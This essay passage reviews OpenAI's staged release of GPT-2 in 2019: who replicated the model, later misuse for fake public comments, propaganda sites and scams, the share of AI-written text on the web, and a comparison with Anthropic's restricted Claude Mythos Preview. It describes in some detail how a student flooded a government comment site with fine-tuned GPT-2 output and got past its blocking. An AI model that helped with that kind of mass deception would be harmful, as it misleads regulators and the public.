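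OpenAI also monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed it to the media attention in February, so some people had evidently got the idea from the warning. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. State agencies are particularly hard to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

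By autumn, the case for withholding the model had become weak. Withholding it could slow amateurs, but they had shown little ability to do harm, and OpenAI could neither slow professionals nor monitor them properly. This doesn't make OpenAI's caution in February unreasonable, because it learned about the amateurs by releasing small models and seeing what people did with them.

### Who rebuilt GPT-2

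OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Zellers and his colleagues were among the first to publish a similar model. They built the model, Grover, in April and May with the Allen Institute for AI, and it could write fake news articles and detect them. They kept the largest version off the internet but sent it to researchers who asked by e-mail. Zellers told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching their names on Google.

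In early June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had never worked with this kind of model. He had spent around 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, called him and described how propagandists might use such a program, but Leahy still meant to publish.

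A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent machines safe, then changed Leahy's mind. The researcher told him that this model would probably do little harm, but that people should get used to respecting a laboratory's request for time. Leahy accepted this argument about norms, though the argument about danger had not persuaded him.

Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. His *Addendum* gives its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, as 109.47, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as the number of equally likely words it would be choosing among, so lower is better. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, but feared that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model. The episode shows that copying a design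 is easier than matching its performance, which critics who expected a quick replication had tended to overlook.

On 22 August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a model of GPT-2's full size online. Two days earlier, OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet published one. The students' model, OpenGPT-2, predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. They had used $500,000 of free computing from Google, but most of it went on failed attempts to improve on their first try. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could build such a model for under $10,000.

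Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, which was larger than GPT-2 and easier for users to steer towards a chosen style or subject. Its developers did not consult OpenAI's policy staff before publishing. Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21, by contrast, kept to OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the fears about fake news were exaggerated. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but withheld the weights, a decision Cameron attributed to fear of bad press.

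### How much time did the delay buy?

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. The delay had therefore lost most of its effect by the time OpenAI released the full model in November, and Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release it.

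Some of those models existed because OpenAI had withheld its own. Leahy said OpenAI had made GPT-2 into a myth, and that it was "much cooler to do something scary". The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it, and Zellers's group had similar reasons for building Grover. Google's cloud-computing staff had a commercial motive for helping, since researchers who trained large models on Google's chips were likely to keep using those chips.

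Replication can shorten the delay from withholding a model, but it can't make the full model available sooner than immediate publication would have. The lasting drawback is that more people learned to train large models, and some published their code. Better access for researchers would have removed part of the motive for replication.

OpenAI may also have worried too early. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Simon Willison (2024) quotes a retrospective essay in which Clark compares the decision to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

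Training a model like GPT-2 has become far cheaper since 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy puts OpenAI's original cost at about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's chips. In October 2025 he published nanochat, a small program for training language models. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that 12 hours on rented hardware, at about $24 an hour (some $290 in total), produced a model slightly better than GPT-2. By January 2026 Karpathy had cut this to about three hours and $73, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). Karpathy's comparison with GPT-2 uses an average over 22 standard tests, which do not directly measure how well a model writes fake news.

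Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year. If it was already falling at that rate in 2019, it halved during the nine months of the staged release.

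## How does the reasoning look now?

People have since done everything on OpenAI's 2019 list of feared misuses, but mostly with models that appeared years after GPT-2. There is little sign that anyone did serious harm with GPT-2 itself, although its full weights have been public since November 2019. The list omitted cheap content made for money, the use that seems to have changed the internet most.

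### A field test with the smallest model

In late October 2019, days before OpenAI published the full model, a Harvard student named Max Weiss tried to flood a US government website with machine-written public comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download from February, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in other states. The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them, kept the 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and had a program on an old laptop submit them over four days.

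Weiss's machine-written comments made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 comments the site received. He then asked 108 people to tell his comments from the others, after checking that they could spot obvious machine text. They were right 49.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

The test confirmed Zelikman's fear that a language model could word every fake comment differently. It also counts against withholding the larger models, at least for short texts, because the smallest one was good enough once someone discarded half of its output. The website was the weak point, since it blocked Weiss's laptop only after 897 comments, and he sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. He recommended CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

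Few people seem to have followed his example. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the Administrative Law Review, concluded that such comments were not yet a crisis for American regulators.

### Fake news and propaganda

In *Machine-Made Media* (2023), Hanley and Durumeric searched more than 15 million articles from 3,074 news sites for synthetic ones. In January 2022, two years after the full GPT-2 came out, their detector flagged 0.39 per cent of articles on sites known for misinformation and 0.88 per cent on mainstream sites. Its false-alarm rate in tests was 1 per cent, so errors alone could account for both figures. By May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the shares had risen to 2.22 per cent on misinformation sites and 1.39 per cent on mainstream sites. The increase on misinformation sites is much harder to attribute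 to error.

The best-measured case of AI-assisted propaganda dates from that September. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation that spread invented stories about Ukraine. Its operators had been copying articles almost word for word from sites such as RT and The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September 2023 they switched to using a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. They failed to delete some of the model's notes. One named OpenAI's GPT-3, and another mentioned a "cynical tone" towards NATO and the US government.

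*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that after the switch the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before it, on a wider range of topics. The researchers also showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from one period or the other. Both sets moved readers towards the article's point of view, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible whichever set they read.

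The operators could already get persuasive prose free by copying it, so the model gave them volume and control over the slant. Wack and colleagues concede that other things may have changed at the site in the same month. They also think the rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. The site's best-known invention, a story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread because tens of thousands of people repeated it, including members of Congress.

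By 2025 propagandists could do the same work without OpenAI. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) studied 2,646 French articles that a pro-Russian campaign had published on 84 imitation news sites. On 50 of the sites they found traces of the instructions given to the model, including a ten-point checklist that called for condemning Emmanuel Macron and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. To identify the model, they had seven language models rewrite the articles, on the assumption that language models change machine-written text less than human writing. The results pointed to Meta's Llama 3 family and probably also to models from the French company Mistral.

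Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3 and of many Mistral models, so no company could have stopped such a campaign by closing an account. OpenAI had this danger in mind when it withheld GPT-2's weights.

It is much less clear how many people such campaigns influence. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), OpenAI described a batch of AI-written posts, some of which got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. It concluded that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. In another case, OpenAI placed a China-linked campaign in the lowest category of an impact scale because the posts had not spread beyond one platform. OpenAI is judging the misuse of its own product, and it can assess only the campaigns it catches.

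One of the operations OpenAI caught still needed a great deal of human labour. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described operations against critics of the Chinese government that used at least hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own computers. ChatGPT refused to help him plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but his later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

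### Impersonation, scams and spam

OpenAI's February report also describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who invented law firms and posed as real lawyers and as the FBI's internet-crime unit. They offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. They used ChatGPT to imitate a lawyer's style and to forge a bar association card, but most often to translate messages. In 2019 OpenAI had listed better translation among the benefits of models like GPT-2.

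Another group in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, and human operators took over later. The group's messages suggest that it was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and had limited the length of generated texts because earlier propagandists had written long articles. The limit made little difference. Meanwhile, users were writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies, which OpenAI either had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common.

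Case reports like these establish that people misuse the models, but not how much of the world's spam, phishing or fake reviews is synthetic.

### Clark's verdict and the flood of cheap text

In June 2024, Jack Clark reviewed the forecasts in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He had been OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and had since co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. He wrote that "everything we listed here happened", but mostly with far better systems that came out much later, and so far with less effect than he had expected. He thought the most disruptive use was probably low-grade content that people generated to make money online, which OpenAI had not identified as a misuse.

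Clark blamed the bad timing on how his team had thought about the problem. They had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model, but few organisations have comparable skills. Large-scale misuse began only once there were products as simple to use as ChatGPT. He also conceded that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support each of its warnings, as the EFF had complained in 2019.

Measurements of the web fit his account of the timing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose by 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023, then by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

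The flat early years are weaker evidence about GPT-2 than they look, because the researchers calibrated their detectors on old pages and assumed few of them were synthetic. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) made no such correction in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, for the Pew Research Center. Their detector flagged about 1.1 per cent of English-language .com pages in both early 2021 and mid-2022, so it also showed no growth before ChatGPT. However, a detector built for recent models may miss GPT-2's prose.

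Estimates of how much text is now AI-generated vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) gives figures from the company Graphite, which looked only at articles and their publication dates.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
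| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages published since ChatGPT | Over a third |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English-language articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

The estimates of 33 and 10 per cent both cover English-language pages from the same archive, and both teams used a detector called Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and adjusted for synthetic pages the detectors miss and human pages they wrongly flag. The true level is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, but both teams found a steep rise. Graphite's share has stopped growing, but this is compatible with that rise because the share among all pages keeps growing as long as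 new pages are more often synthetic than old ones.

Seabrook's "burst water main of babble" came closer to this than anything on OpenAI's list. So far, though, AI text has mostly appeared where few people look. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the bottom tier and 11.6 per cent in the top one, and the two lowest tiers accounted for 79 per cent of the growth since 2021. According to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, Graphite found that most AI-generated articles do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers.

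Seabrook also feared that machines would train on their own prose. Developers do take much of their training text from Common Crawl, and Visokay and colleagues warn that future models may write less like people and more like earlier models.

### What did the episode mean?

In March 2025 OpenAI gave its own explanation for its caution over GPT-2, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Developers who expect a leap can only practise for it by treating the weaker systems they have with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It therefore favoured iterative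 deployment, releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release before leaving OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he said none of the caution had been based on expecting a sudden leap. He argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that caution can be right even if the harm never comes, and worried that OpenAI was preparing to dismiss any concern that lacked overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

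Brundage is more convincing about the motive. The February 2019 post discussed malicious uses and publication norms and did not mention a sudden leap. GPT-2's scores had improved steadily with size, and Clark recalls that the staff looked at the model and saw all the successors they could build by making it bigger. Gradual progress was itself a reason to worry. OpenAI's version fits Cameron's wish to establish norms early, but people can also rehearse for a gradual change.

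Brundage claims too much about what OpenAI did. His description fits the staged release from May 2019 onwards, but not the open-ended refusal in February. OpenAI also seems to have had trouble describing this accurately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version of the 2025 post that says "we didn't release the model". The current version says "initially didn't release", which is more accurate.

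Mowshowitz sides with Brundage and writes that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. He adds that iterative deployment is meant to test a release while the developer can still turn the system off, and that this is what happened with GPT-2. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI could have stopped before releasing the next size but could not recall the weights it had already published.

### From withholding weights to controlling access

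OpenAI solved that problem with GPT-3. In June 2020 it began offering the model through an API, which let developers send text to OpenAI's servers and get the model's continuation back, while OpenAI kept the weights. It started with a small group of users, reviewed what they wanted to build and limited how much text they could generate. It then let in more people over time, rather than releasing larger and larger models, and ended the waiting list once it felt able to catch misuse.

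The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how other companies also began testing their models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, usually without withholding anything for long. Providing access through an interface lets a company learn from misuse and stop it, but it doesn't resolve the academics' 2019 complaint, because researchers can study only what the company lets them access.

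In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it still fell short of the level OpenAI classes as high-risk. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that developers who share weights should consider how a malicious person could alter the model. In 2019 it had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write Amazon reviews, but had not systematically tested what the most dangerous version of the model could do.

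The closest parallel to GPT-2 came in April 2026, when Anthropic kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Dario Amodei, who had explained the GPT-2 decision to Seabrook, runs Anthropic, and Clark had taken charge of its new research institute in March. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could use them.

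| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Attacks on software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Sample texts and test scores, but no experiment on misuse | Previously unknown flaws and working exploits |
| Who had access at first | A few journalists | More than 50 organisations |
| Main purpose of the delay | Discussion of risks and publication norms | Repairing software |

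The evidence in 2026 was much stronger because Anthropic had tested the dangerous ability directly. In one Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An exploit either works or it doesn't, and the software's maker can confirm the flaw and fix it. A fake news story does harm only if people spread and believe it, and there is no equivalent fix. OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" was loose in 2019, but it fit Project Glasswing quite exactly.

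Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which also stood to gain from the publicity. The Decoder quotes several outsiders who took the danger seriously. The developer Simon Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement, but he expected the caution to be warranted this time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been obviously wrong or poor until they suddenly improved about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg were describing AI tools generally, so their remarks support the trend but not Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview.

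Iterative deployment works less well when a model's ability jumps suddenly. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan in 2025 that the approach works best when developers release often and change little each time. The previous model had managed two exploits, which gave people little warning that the next would manage 181.

On 9 June 2026, two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could still tighten the safeguards or close accounts.
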